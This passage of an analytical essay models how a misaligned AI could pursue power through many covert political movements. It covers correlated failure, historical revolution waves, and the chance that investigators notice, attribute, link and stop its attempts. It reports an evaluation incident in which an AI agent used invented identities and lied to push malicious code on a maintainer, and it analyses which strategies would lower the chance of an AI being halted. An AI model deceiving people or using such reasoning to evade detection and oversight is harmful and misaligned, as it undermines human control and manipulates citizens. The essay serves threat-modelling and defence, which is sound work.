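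The same researchers simulated a job market, where an applicant can make many attempts and needs only one to succeed. Up to 20 firms rank the same applicants for the same job, and each interviews the top quarter. If the firms ranked people at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview from any of the 20 would be 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. The models' shared errors may explain only part of this, because some applicants were a poor fit for the job and would have gained little from applying 20 times, whoever read the applications. Movements can likewise fail because the AI repeats a mistake or because it keeps offering people something they don't want.

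Studies of open-ended writing are more relevant here than studies of exam questions, because political campaigns have no right answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored their similarity in meaning on a scale with a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

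These scores are less striking than they look. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the only baseline was pairs of responses to unrelated requests, which have little in common. They compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one likening time to a river and one likening it to a thief. Such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs behind the original scores exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. There is still no comparison with people. In the new sample, 80.5% of the metaphors for time included a river, but people have also used that metaphor since antiquity.

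*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on political material. It put the questions from 195 *New York Times* debates, each answered by several invited writers, to five leading models. Of the human essays, 65.3% made a main argument that no other writer in the debate substantially shared, compared with 3.4% of the models' essays. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of sterility. Some of the nine human writers agreed, but others wrote about religious purification or the futility of rigid control in suburban life. The models' supporting points also tended to be general and hedged, while people's were concrete and specific to the topic. A movement that grows out of a local grievance needs concrete arguments. Campaigns that all sound alike would also be easier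 to trace to one source.

Inventing more characters does not solve the problem by itself. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas each, defined by up to 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies, and had every persona fill in a personality questionnaire. Answers from 2,058 real people spread fairly evenly over the range of possible personalities, while those from most of the models bunched into clusters. Going from 50 personas to 1,100 barely widened the range they covered. Most of these models were fairly small, so a stronger one might play more varied characters, but a thousand personas run by one model may still amount to far fewer distinct characters.

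None of these researchers studied bids for power, and their similarity scores can't be used as the correlation in the formula. The same speeches might get different results in Peru and Poland, and one police force might stop two campaigns that have nothing else in common.

### The revolutions of 1848

Attempts can also fail together when they have no common founder. On 24 February 1848, a revolution in Paris overthrew King Louis Philippe of France. Protests broke out in Baden on 27 February, in Stuttgart on 3 March, and in Munich, Vienna, Berlin and Copenhagen by the end of March. Few of these challenges achieved much. The main lasting gains came in Denmark, Piedmont and, to a lesser extent, the Netherlands, where rulers made reforms before anyone could force them to.

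In *Making Waves*, the political scientist Kurt Weyland compares this wave of uprisings with later ones. He measures how long a challenge took to spread from the event that inspired it, and how far each country then moved on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic).

| Wave | Average delay | Average change in Polity score |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, 1830–31 | 0.4 years | about +0.4 |
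| Europe, 1847–50 | 0.1 years | about +1 |
| Europe, 1916–19 | 1.3 years | +4 |
| South America, 1974–90 | 5 years | +11 |

Weyland concludes from the last three rows that the faster a wave spread, the less it achieved. The 1830–31 wave fits less well, because it spread more slowly than the 1848 wave but had smaller measured gains. However, he notes that the scale understates progress in Belgium and misses Britain's electoral reform of 1832. The comparison also covers only three or four waves, and much else changed between 1848 and 1990.

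His explanation is that people in 1848 drew a hasty inference. They gave a dramatic event abroad more attention than it deserved (psychologists call this the availability heuristic) and assumed from that one case that their own country was similar enough for the same thing to work (the representativeness heuristic). But the rulers of central and eastern Europe were more secure than Louis Philippe. They kept command of their armies and used them to take back their early concessions and suppress the protests. The uprisings used the same method at about the same time, relied on the same mistaken belief and met the same kind of obstacle, so counting each city as a separate attempt would greatly overstate the number of independent attempts.

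By 1917 mass parties and trade unions existed, and their leaders had better information and more experience than a crowd. The Russian revolutions of that year caused some immediate unrest elsewhere in Europe, but the leaders thought the middle of a world war was a bad time to challenge a government and worked to calm their followers. They pressed for democracy after Germany and Austria lost the war, and got it in both countries. Weyland had already argued in *Diffusion Dynamics in European and Latin American Democratization* (2009) that party leaders wait for favourable circumstances before they copy a foreign success.

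*The Arab Spring* (2012) finds that the pattern of 1848 recurred in 2011, when people in other countries overestimated how much their own countries resembled Tunisia after its dictator fell, rose up quickly and gained little. Weyland (2016), in *Patterns of Diffusion*, adds that efforts to copy other countries in overthrowing democracy, as in Europe between the world wars and in Latin America in the 1960s and 1970s, have spread more slowly and succeeded more often. Organised bodies such as the military usually led those efforts.

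In *Making Democratic Waves*, a review of the book, the political scientist Sheri Berman (2016) doubts that organisation explains so much. She argues that the coalitions of 1848 failed largely because their members agreed on little beyond disliking the existing rulers. They disagreed about whether to seek full democracy, whether to change the economy as well, and how different ethnic groups would share power. Better organisation might only have made their fights longer and bloodier. On this account, the attempts still shared a cause of failure, but waiting for a better moment would not have removed it.

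We can't use these waves to estimate the success rate of a persuasion-led bid for power, because many of them were uprisings and success meant progress towards democracy. They do show that attempts in different countries under different leaders may be far from independent. An AI would probably have better information than a crowd in 1848 and could wait as the party leaders did. But if it launches a thousand movements at once, they all depend on the same choice of timing. And if it copies its first successful movement everywhere else, it risks assuming too hastily, as the crowds in Berlin did after Paris, that what worked in one place will work in another.

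### What variety can remove

An AI could vary its methods, target countries and timing instead of making the same attempt a thousand times. Weyland's account of South America supports this. The opposition in 1848 had relied entirely on copying Paris, while South American parties in the 1970s and 1980s had several foreign models to choose from, and Spain's negotiated transition became the main one. Trying different approaches took longer, but Weyland thinks it made eventual success more likely.

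Language models can vary more than they do by default. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon (2026) evolved a set of personas to differ from one another and had a model respond through them. On a test that asks for alternative uses of an object, this raised the diversity of responses by 78.8% over giving the task alone. When Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reworded their requests for metaphors, the responses also spread out, but the effective number of separate ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a rise that could easily be chance.

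In the debate study, asking for varied essays raised the share of unique main arguments from 3.4% to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model. Yet a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. All five models together produced 73.9%. According to Kim, Chang and colleagues, these included nearly every argument that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made. An AI that prompts itself for variety would therefore get some, but would be most likely to miss unusual ideas.

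An AI could vary its attempts more by using other companies' models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used patterns in the writing of 38 models to estimate how different the models were, and checked how often pairs of them gave the same wrong answers on ten sets of exam questions. After correcting for chance, the measure of shared failure was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, for the most different. They did not test whether deliberately picking different models improves a group's results.

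A study of legal questions better shows how much variety helps when one success is enough. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. A vote fails when most of the models share an error, while an AI seeking power needs only one attempt to avoid it. The AI could also tell which attempt had succeeded by seeing which movement had taken office. Trying all 15 models thus cut the failure rate from the best model's 9.5% to 1.6%, but two independent models as good as the best one would have cut it further, to 0.9%.

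Using other models is risky for the AI because they may not share its goals, and the same is true of human proxies. If the AI let its proxies write their own speeches and choose their own causes, they would add the variety that models lack, but they might then use their power for something else. The more tightly the AI controls its political movements, the more likely they are to share its mistakes.

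Trying again elsewhere helps when the cause of failure is local. Voters in one country may be content while those in another are desperate. But some audiences are now more connected. If AI swarms make people distrust unknown voices online, as one of the researchers quoted earlier expects, that distrust could spread across borders and weaken every movement that starts without a following.

Waiting helps when the timing is wrong. Chile's opposition challenged the dictatorship from 1983 to 1985 and moved the country's Polity score by one point. A second effort, from 1986 to 1989, moved it by 14 points. Weyland records no change from the first effort in Bolivia and a gain of 15 points from the second.

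It is harder to tell whether obstacles such as loyal security forces would make attempts fail together. Soldiers' obedience in one country may have little to do with soldiers' obedience in another, in which case an AI working in many countries may find one where the army won't defend the government. But nearly every government pays its soldiers, chooses their commanders and punishes mutiny, so loyalty has similar causes almost everywhere. An AI could avoid a fight by having its movement win elections, but it would still need the army to obey the winner.

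The second world from the start of this section shows why it matters whether a cause of failure is local. Suppose that each country has a 10% chance of being open, independently of the others, and that an attempt in an open country succeeds 10% of the time. A thousand attempts in a single country have about a 10% chance of producing at least one success. If the AI instead makes 20 attempts in each of 50 countries, the chance rises to about 99%. If there is also a 50% chance that something blocks such attempts everywhere, for example because people will not follow a movement whose leaders they have never met, the chance of at least one success falls to about 49.5%, and adding countries or attempts cannot raise it above 50%.

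If there is a chance c that some cause defeats every attempt the AI could make, the chance of at least one success can't exceed 1 − c. Anyone reassured by the low success rate therefore has to identify a cause of failure that would persist across methods, places and times. Reasons why movements fail in particular countries are not enough, because the AI could get around them by spreading its attempts over many countries.

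### Winning in many places or none

Correlation makes total failure more likely, but it does not change the expected number of successes, which is still np. Successes therefore come in larger groups when they do occur. With 100 attempts and an average success rate of 1%, the expected number is one in both of the original worlds, but the chance of five or more successes is about 0.3% in the first, where attempts are independent, and 9.8% in the second.

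The end of communist rule in eastern Europe in 1989 fits this pattern. The wave spread fast, and many of the new democracies lasted. The hasty-inference account would suggest a fast wave that achieved little, because the regimes had spent decades preventing independent organisation. According to Berman, Weyland attributes the outcome to these governments' dependence on Moscow, which made their fall nearly certain once Moscow withdrew its support. That support was a single obstacle protecting all of them, so its removal gave challengers in several countries an opening at the same time.

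## What happens after a failed attempt is noticed

Attempts run by the same AI can also fail together, because someone who discovers one can use it to find the rest. The formula for independent attempts doesn't account for this. If a new party collapses in Portugal, an unrelated party in Chile is unaffected. But if one AI organised both, an investigation in Portugal may lead to the AI, and the Chilean party will then lose its organiser, however well it was doing.

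A failed attempt ends the whole programme only if four things happen:

1. Someone notices the attempt and finds something suspicious about it.
2. Investigators recognise it as the work of an AI pursuing its own goals, rather than of a person using AI as a tool.
3. They link it to the AI's other attempts, meaning that they realise the attempts come from the same source.
4. People with the power to stop all the attempts do so.

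The halting chance, d, is the chance that a failed attempt leads to all of this. It is the product of the chances of the four steps, where the chance of each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened. That assumption matters, because linking is much easier for investigators who already know which AI to look at and can read its records. Suppose that the chances are 0.5 for noticing, 0.4 for recognising, 0.5 for linking and 0.5 for stopping. Then

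d = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05.

Each step has roughly an even chance, yet 19 failures in 20 leave the programme running. Nobody has measured any of these chances.

### Attempts made one after another

Suppose that an AI makes one attempt at a time and never runs out of attempts. Let L be its chance of succeeding eventually. The first attempt succeeds with chance p. It fails with chance 1 − p, and the programme then survives with chance 1 − d. If it survives, the AI is back where it started and again has chance L. So

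L = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)L,

and solving for L gives

L = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of ending the programme, the AI's chance of ever succeeding is at most 0.01/0.0595, or about 17%. Unlimited attempts would make success certain if nothing ever stopped the programme, but here the AI makes only about 17 attempts on average before it succeeds or someone stops it. Its chance of having succeeded already reaches 16% by the 50th attempt, so being able to make a million attempts instead of a thousand makes almost no difference.

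The limit is very sensitive to the weakest step. If the chance of linking falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the other steps stay the same, d falls to 0.5% and the limit rises to 67%.

| Success rate per attempt (p) | Limit if d = 0.5% | Limit if d = 5% | Limit if d = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 17% | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

When p and d are both small, the limit is close to p/(p + d), so it depends on their ratio. An AI with a success rate of one in 10,000 and unlimited attempts would have an even chance of eventually succeeding if one failure in 10,000 ended its programme. If 5% of failures ended it, the chance would be about one in 500.

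### One success or one capture

People in computer security often say that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) made the same point to Margaret Thatcher in October 1984, after its bomb in a Brighton hotel failed to kill her. The usual reply is that an intruder has to get through every stage of a break-in unnoticed, so a defender needs to catch them only once.

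The chance that investigators link one attempt to another determines which saying applies to a programme of many attempts. Suppose the chances of the other three steps stay at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. If investigators never link attempts, d is zero and an AI with unlimited attempts eventually succeeds, as in the attacker's saying. If they always link them, d is 10% and the AI's chance of success is limited to 9%. If all four steps are certain, the first failure ends the programme, so the AI's chance of success is p.

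A single alarm can expose a whole break-in to a company's network, because the intruder has to move from machine to machine and one defender owns them all. An AI that bids for power in 20 countries faces different police forces and election authorities in each, and none of them can see the whole effort. The AI's developer comes closest to being a single defender, because it can examine what its model does on the developer's own machines.

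Investigators may also link only some of the attempts. In June 1985 police arrested the man who had planted the Brighton bomb, along with other IRA members who were planning more bombings with him in a Glasgow flat. The arrests prevented those attacks, but the IRA's campaign went on for years. Similarly, if investigators find only the AI's attempts in one country, the AI loses those but can continue elsewhere.

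### Which operations people notice

It is hard to measure how often people notice covert persuasion, because unnoticed cases leave no record. An experiment by University of Zurich researchers is a useful exception, since they knew exactly what there was to find. They secretly used AI to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the AI accounts left more than 1,700 comments under assumed identities, including that of a domestic violence counsellor, and that the researchers then disclosed the experiment to the moderators. Neither the moderators nor Reddit had known about it, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

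Reddit's automated spam filters shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts (62%), according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. A shadowban hides an account's posts without telling whoever runs it. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* gives a total of 13 accounts, the number left after those bans. Despite the bans, nobody concluded that one team was running all the accounts, and the experiment lasted for months.

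The response was quick once the researchers admitted to the experiment. The moderators told the forum's users early on a Saturday in April 2025. By Monday evening, Reddit's top lawyer had announced that the company had banned every account involved and was preparing legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish their results, and the university gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers were not seeking power, and the forum's users had asked for arguments. Still, the case shows that people may notice many parts of an operation without recognising the whole, and a misaligned AI would have no reason to confess.

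Reports by AI companies and platforms describe what investigators found but don't show how much the investigators missed. OpenAI says it has disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, including scams and hacking as well as influence operations. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes three influence networks, from China, Iran and Romania. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for the report, so they aren't typical even of the misuse it found.

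Some operations go unreported for a long time. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel that published an index of national sovereignty favourable to Russia. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked on its website, 34 were copies of other people's work. The operators had registered the website in February 2025, 18 months before the report, and OpenAI knew of no earlier account of the campaign.

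Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. A similar method could estimate how many operations go unnoticed. Suppose company A has found 20 operations, company B has separately found 30, and six are on both lists. Company A has then found a fifth of company B's operations. If it has also found a fifth of all operations, there are about 100, and 56 of them are on neither list. The real total would probably be higher, because companies share tips, which puts more of the same operations on both lists, and because an operation that is hard for one company to find may be hard for the other too. Nobody has published lists that would allow even this rough estimate for bids for power.

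### A person using AI, or the AI itself

Finding AI-written material no longer narrows the list of suspects. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says that every influence network it describes used generative AI, from profile photos to automatic production of text, images and video. In all nine of Anthropic's cases, investigators traced the work to people, including government officials, state media staff, advertising firms and members of an exiled opposition movement. An investigator who found a misaligned AI's failed campaign would therefore have good reason to suspect a human customer. The AI company would ban the customer's account, if there was one, and consider the matter closed. On this evidence, the estimated 0.4 chance of recognising an AI's own work may be too high.

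The most relevant case so far is a hacking test in which an AI tried to persuade people, though it was not a bid for power. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity challenges with seven AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given the models internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

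In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The agent used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. SC Media reports that a 24-year-old outsider warned the maintainer about the malware. The agent denied the charge. According to the technical report quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), it then used a second account to pose as another person who had checked the code and found nothing wrong. The maintainer refused to accept the code.

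The outsider and the maintainer could defeat this attempt without knowing who or what was behind it. AISI could recognise an AI's work much more easily, because it was running the agent and had a record of everything the agent did. On the morning of 28 July, after the agents had been active for about three days, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff began reading the records within minutes. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened, and it is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

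AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. Some of the instructions were faulty and led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The incident shows an AI using false identities to pressure a person without being told to, but it isn't evidence of an AI that wants power, because the agent was trying to finish a task that people had given it.

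### Finding the other attempts

Detection usually depends on similarity. Schroeder and colleagues explain that investigators look for accounts that behave so alike that they are unlikely to be independent. The shared habits that make one AI's attempts fail together may therefore also make those attempts easier to detect.

Anthropic's largest example is a commercial operation that produced at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It had around 70 fake local news sites, which took different political sides for audiences in different countries. On 11 September 2025, its sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. Investigators found that the sites shared infrastructure, and traced them to a single operator account belonging to an advertising agency in France. In another case, people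 working for an exiled Iranian opposition movement shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. Anthropic still connected them and found that they followed the same instructions.

Similarities between two operations do not always establish that they are connected. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One posted about data centres and electricity prices, and the other criticised American tariffs. An account connected with the tariff group had also posted images that an earlier Chinese operation had used. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, this overlap strengthens the impression that the two operations are connected but is not enough to establish it.

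Most of these links connect websites or accounts within one operation, so they join parts of a single attempt. Linking a party in Peru to a religious movement in Poland would be harder, especially if each had human leaders who wrote their own speeches. The French agency's network is the closest example to this because it supported different causes in different countries, but the investigators still had shared infrastructure to follow.

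A company may also need outside help to link one attempt to another. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), hostile operators seldom keep to one platform, and some use more than one company's AI models. Each company then sees only part of the operation. Anthropic found a political campaign in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI, and a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside researchers. The chance of linking attempts therefore depends partly on whether companies, governments and journalists share what they find.

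A larger programme gives investigators more pairs of attempts to compare. Ten attempts contain 45 pairs, while 100 contain 4,950. If investigators had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of connecting each pair, they would have a 4% chance of making at least one connection among ten attempts and a 99% chance among 100. In practice, they can compare only the attempts they have noticed, and pairs that are hard to connect are probably hard for the same reasons. Still, the chance that a noticed failure halts the programme is unlikely to stay fixed as the programme grows, because later failures can lead investigators to more earlier attempts, with the fiftieth leading to as many as 49.

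### Stopping the programme

Takedown reports describe many operations that were interrupted but few that ended. Meta writes, "Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." Its main example is Doppelganger, a covert Russian campaign that the company first exposed in 2022. Activity on Meta's platforms stopped suddenly in late January 2026, resumed in March with advertisements aimed at Hungary's election, and returned to its usual French and German audiences in late May. Meanwhile, the organisations behind it started a series of smaller campaigns with different methods. Four years after first exposing the operation, Meta had identified the people responsible and linked their campaigns, but had not stopped them.

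Other companies report the same problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably from Russia, that returned. Anthropic banned a man in Bangladesh who had used 29 accounts to produce fake news for supporters of an opposition party, and it expects whoever was behind the operation to try again.

Bans often fail against human operators because the operators can switch to another tool. A misaligned AI may be more vulnerable. If it runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can shut down the AI itself as well as its accounts, which would be like arresting everyone behind Doppelganger at once. AISI ended all its evaluation runs within an hour of the alert and disabled internal access to its most capable models. But that response covered only AISI's own systems, and stopping a test is far less disruptive than withdrawing a product that many businesses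 depend on. A developer with ambiguous evidence from one failed campaign might keep selling the model and monitor it more closely.

The formula also assumes that a halt is permanent. If a developer pauses a model for a few weeks and restarts it with the same goals, the AI loses time but can still make its remaining attempts. Retraining ends the attempts only if it changes the AI's goals or makes the AI unable to continue. If the AI has persuaded people to run copies elsewhere, its developer can no longer stop it without help from others. The chance of stopping an AI may therefore differ a great deal depending on whether its developer fully controls it or it has already spread.

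### Attempts made at the same time

If an AI made one attempt at a time and each took five years, 17 attempts would take 85 years. An AI that wanted power sooner would have to run many attempts at once, and what happened to the rest would depend on how quickly people responded to the first failures.

Suppose an AI starts 100 bids for power on the same day. Ninety collapse within a year, and the other ten take five years to mature, at which point each has a one-in-ten chance of winning. If nobody intervenes, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Now suppose each of the 90 early failures has a 5% chance of leading to a halt to all remaining bids. The chance that none does is 0.95^90, or about 1%. If the halt comes before the surviving bids mature, the AI's overall chance of success falls to about 0.6%. If the halt takes longer than the remaining four years, the chance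 is still about 65%.

In this example, the AI does worse by making its bids at the same time than by making them one at a time, because early failures expose bids that might have won. This result depends heavily on the linking chance. If that is 5%, each failure has only a 0.5% chance of leading to a halt, and the AI's overall chance of success is about 41% even if the response is immediate.

Most known response times are short compared with the years a party or movement usually needs to gain power. AISI took an hour after its alert, and Reddit took less than three days after the moderators' announcement. Anthropic's *Disrupting AI espionage* describes a hacking case in which investigators spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them. Even the International Burke Institute's 18 months would leave time to stop a bid that took five years. But these figures mostly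 measure how long people took to close accounts or end a test. Stopping an entire programme can take much longer, as it did with Doppelganger.

Some bids for power also develop quickly. In 1848, protests reached Berlin and Vienna within weeks of the revolution in Paris. If a war or financial collapse gave an AI's movements an opening in many countries at once, investigators who needed a year to gather evidence might finish after new governments had taken office. Schroeder and colleagues similarly warn that a politician or journalist targeted by AI-run harassment may leave public life before a monitoring team can tell the coordinated campaign from genuine criticism.

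### Failures that break no law

All this evidence comes from cases in which somebody lied, hacked or broke a platform's rules, but an AI's failed movement might do none of these things. Of the 63 new Dutch parties discussed earlier, 53 never won a seat, and an ordinary election defeat gives the police nothing to investigate. Meta removes covert networks because they coordinate to deceive people about who is behind them, not because of their opinions, so it would have no grounds to act against a party whose real members campaign under their own names.

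If this is right, the first step rarely happens. Suppose the chance of noticing something suspicious about a failed attempt is 2% instead of 50%, and the other steps are as likely as before. The halting chance then falls to 0.2%, and the limit on the AI's chance of success rises from 17% to 83%.

More sensitive detection would not fully solve the problem. Schroeder and colleagues point out that human grassroots activity often comes in bursts, which makes it hard to tell apart from activity coordinated by an AI. Suppose an AI is behind one in 1,000 new movements, and a detection method flags half of those movements but also 1% of the genuine ones. Only about one in 21 flagged movements would then be an AI's. A government that shut down every flagged movement would mostly be suppressing its own citizens, and a democratic government that understood this would want more evidence before it acted.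 That caution is right, but it delays the response and lowers the chance that anyone stops the programme.

The objection is weaker if the AI has to hide its role. A party may obey every law on campaigning and still conceal where its money came from, that its strategist is an AI, or that the same AI advises a party abroad. Many countries require parties to disclose their donors, and journalists look into the backgrounds of people who want to govern. The AI's human proxies could also expose it. If one AI advises every candidate for a group's leadership, most of them lose, and two losers who talked to each other could discover that they had the same adviser.

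Scrutiny of this kind grows with a movement's importance. Suppose that 99 in 100 failures happen while the movement is still tiny, with a halting chance of 0.1%, and that one in 100 happens when it is close to power, with a halting chance of 50%. The average halting chance is then about 0.6%, which limits the chance of eventual success to about 63% when p is 1%. Because nearly all failures are small, close attention to the few large ones does little to limit the number of attempts.

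But movements that are about to win attract the same attention. If journalists and investigators exposed half of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, and each exposure ended the whole programme, the limit would fall from 63% to 31%. Stopping the AI at that stage would not require banning the party. Its members could go on campaigning, and might even win, but without the AI directing them.

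## Who learns from failure

An AI whose programme survives a failure can study what went wrong and try something better. The formulas so far leave this out, because they give every attempt the same success rate, p. If the AI learns, p should rise from one attempt to the next. But governments, rival parties and voters can learn from the same failures, which pushes p down.

### Learning what to say and learning how to win

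An AI bidding for power could use A/B tests to learn within minutes or hours which messages work. It would also have to learn how to gain power, including whom to recruit first, when to run for office, and which rivals to join or fight. This is harder to learn because a bid may take years to succeed or fail, few bids run their course, and a movement's collapse usually has several plausible explanations.

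Suppose one message persuades 50% of listeners and another persuades 51.5%. By a standard sample-size calculation, a tester needs about 17,000 listeners per message to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An AI that talks to millions of people could reach that many in an afternoon. Now suppose one way of building a movement succeeds in taking power 1% of the time and another succeeds 2% of the time. Detecting that difference from wins and losses with the same test takes about 2,300 complete attempts with each method.

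Political campaigns already test their messages. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, an advertisement-testing company. The experiments tested 617 advertisements by 51 campaigns on over 500,000 respondents. Each respondent watched either a campaign's advertisement or an unrelated public service video, then said how they would vote. The researchers had the complete archive, so campaigns couldn't hide disappointing results.

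The average advertisement shifted vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in 2018. In 2020, the average shift was 0.8 points in the presidential race and 1.2 points in the other races. The standard deviation of the true effects was about half the average effect, so advertisements 50% more or less effective than average were common.

Hewitt and colleagues found that almost nothing predicted which advertisements would work better. They checked features that academics and campaign staff think important, such as a negative tone, the choice of speaker, new facts and appeals to emotion. In 39 comparisons across elections, they found only one consistent pattern. Pushier advertisements made people like the candidate more, but the pattern did not hold for vote choice. A campaign therefore has to find its best advertisement by testing, and then test again at the next election. An AI would face the same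 problem in every new country, though it would have the resources to repeat the tests.

To estimate what testing is worth, the researchers ran simulations based on an earlier estimate that each vote gained costs $200 in television advertising. Campaigns with media budgets between $500,000 and $5 million did best when they spent roughly 10% to 13% of the money on experiments. With optimal testing, the richest campaigns spent about $50 less per vote gained than the smallest ones. These results depend on the assumption that an advertisement that does better in a survey also does proportionally better in a real campaign. Hewitt and colleagues expect all the effects to be much smaller in real campaigns.

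How much smaller the effect would be is partly guesswork. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners. The researchers told them that a video had shifted opinion on an immigration policy by 16 percentage points immediately after viewing, and asked how much of that effect would remain a day later if people saw the video as a YouTube advertisement in a real campaign.

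The variation between advertisements also limits what an AI could gain from the millions of tests that the swarm researchers imagine. If effects follow a normal curve with a standard deviation half the average, the best of ten advertisements is about 1.8 times as effective as the average one. The best of 1,000 is about 2.6 times as effective, and the best of a million about 3.4 times. This assumes that the tests identify the best advertisement without error, and that the AI chooses only among advertisements like those campaigns already make.

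Developers can also train the persuader itself, so an AI could do more than choose. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that training models specifically to persuade can make them substantially more persuasive. The researchers also used a second model, called a reward model, to choose among possible replies. They suggest that it had less variation to choose from in the leading companies' models, whose replies were more consistent. The sameness described earlier may therefore also limit what a model can learn by trial and error.

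*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that a misaligned model trained on persuasive examples changed participants' attitudes by an average of 0.178 on the study's scale, 73% more than the 0.103 for a model trained only on conspiracy material. Participants were hardest to persuade on questions such as the effects of social media, where they already had opinions from daily experience. The researchers also tried training a model to favour the preferred response in each pair, but warn that this may not directly improve persuasion.

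Some of this learning needs no people. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, to train a small model to persuade a listener model. The small model also became more persuasive to two other listener models, so it had not just learned the quirks of one. It was still less persuasive than the leading models, and persuading a simulated listener is quite different from persuading a voter.

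In the earlier example, a bid for power had three stages, from gathering a following to taking the state. One bid in ten passed each stage, so p was 0.1%. If the AI learned so much about messages that every bid gathered a following, p would rise to 1%, a large gain for an AI making hundreds of attempts. But p could not rise further until the AI also got better at the later stages, where it would have much less experience to learn from. In 1,000 bids at the original rates, it would make 1,000 attempts to gather a following and only ten to take a state.

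Better messages would probably help somewhat at the later stages, since elections also depend on persuasion. But rivals can run the same tests. Swayable reports in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. If every party improves its messages equally, much of the advantage cancels out.

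The AI could also learn from signs of progress, such as membership, donations and local election results, without waiting to see who takes power. This would give it far more data, but the signs can be misleading. The method that recruits members fastest may attract people who soon leave, and an AI that judged its movements by their growth would keep choosing it.

### Repeated failure in science, business and terrorism

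There is no large record of people trying repeatedly to take over states, but there are records of people failing repeatedly at other things. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security*, studied three of them:

| Record | Attempts | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health, 1985–2015 | 776,721 by 139,091 scientists | Funding |
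| Start-ups backed by venture capital, 1970–2016 | 58,111 involving 253,579 people | A stock market listing or high-value sale within five years of the first investment |
| Terrorist attacks, 1970–2017 | 170,350 by 3,178 organisations | At least one death |

The researchers began with two simple explanations of how failure leads to success. If success is pure luck, later attempts should be no better than earlier ones, and runs of failure should become exponentially rarer as they get longer. If people learn, later attempts should be better, and long runs of failure should be even rarer than they would be by luck alone.

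Neither explanation fits. In all three records, the last failure before a success was better than the first, as measured by the application's score, the size of the investment or the number of people wounded, though for start-ups the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. So people seem to learn, but runs of failure were longer than luck alone would produce.

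Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which every attempt has many parts. A grant application, for example, has a budget, preliminary data and a plan for managing data. Each part has a score between 0 and 1. When people try again, they go through the parts and either reuse the best version from their last m attempts or make a new one. If the best score so far is x, they make a new version with probability

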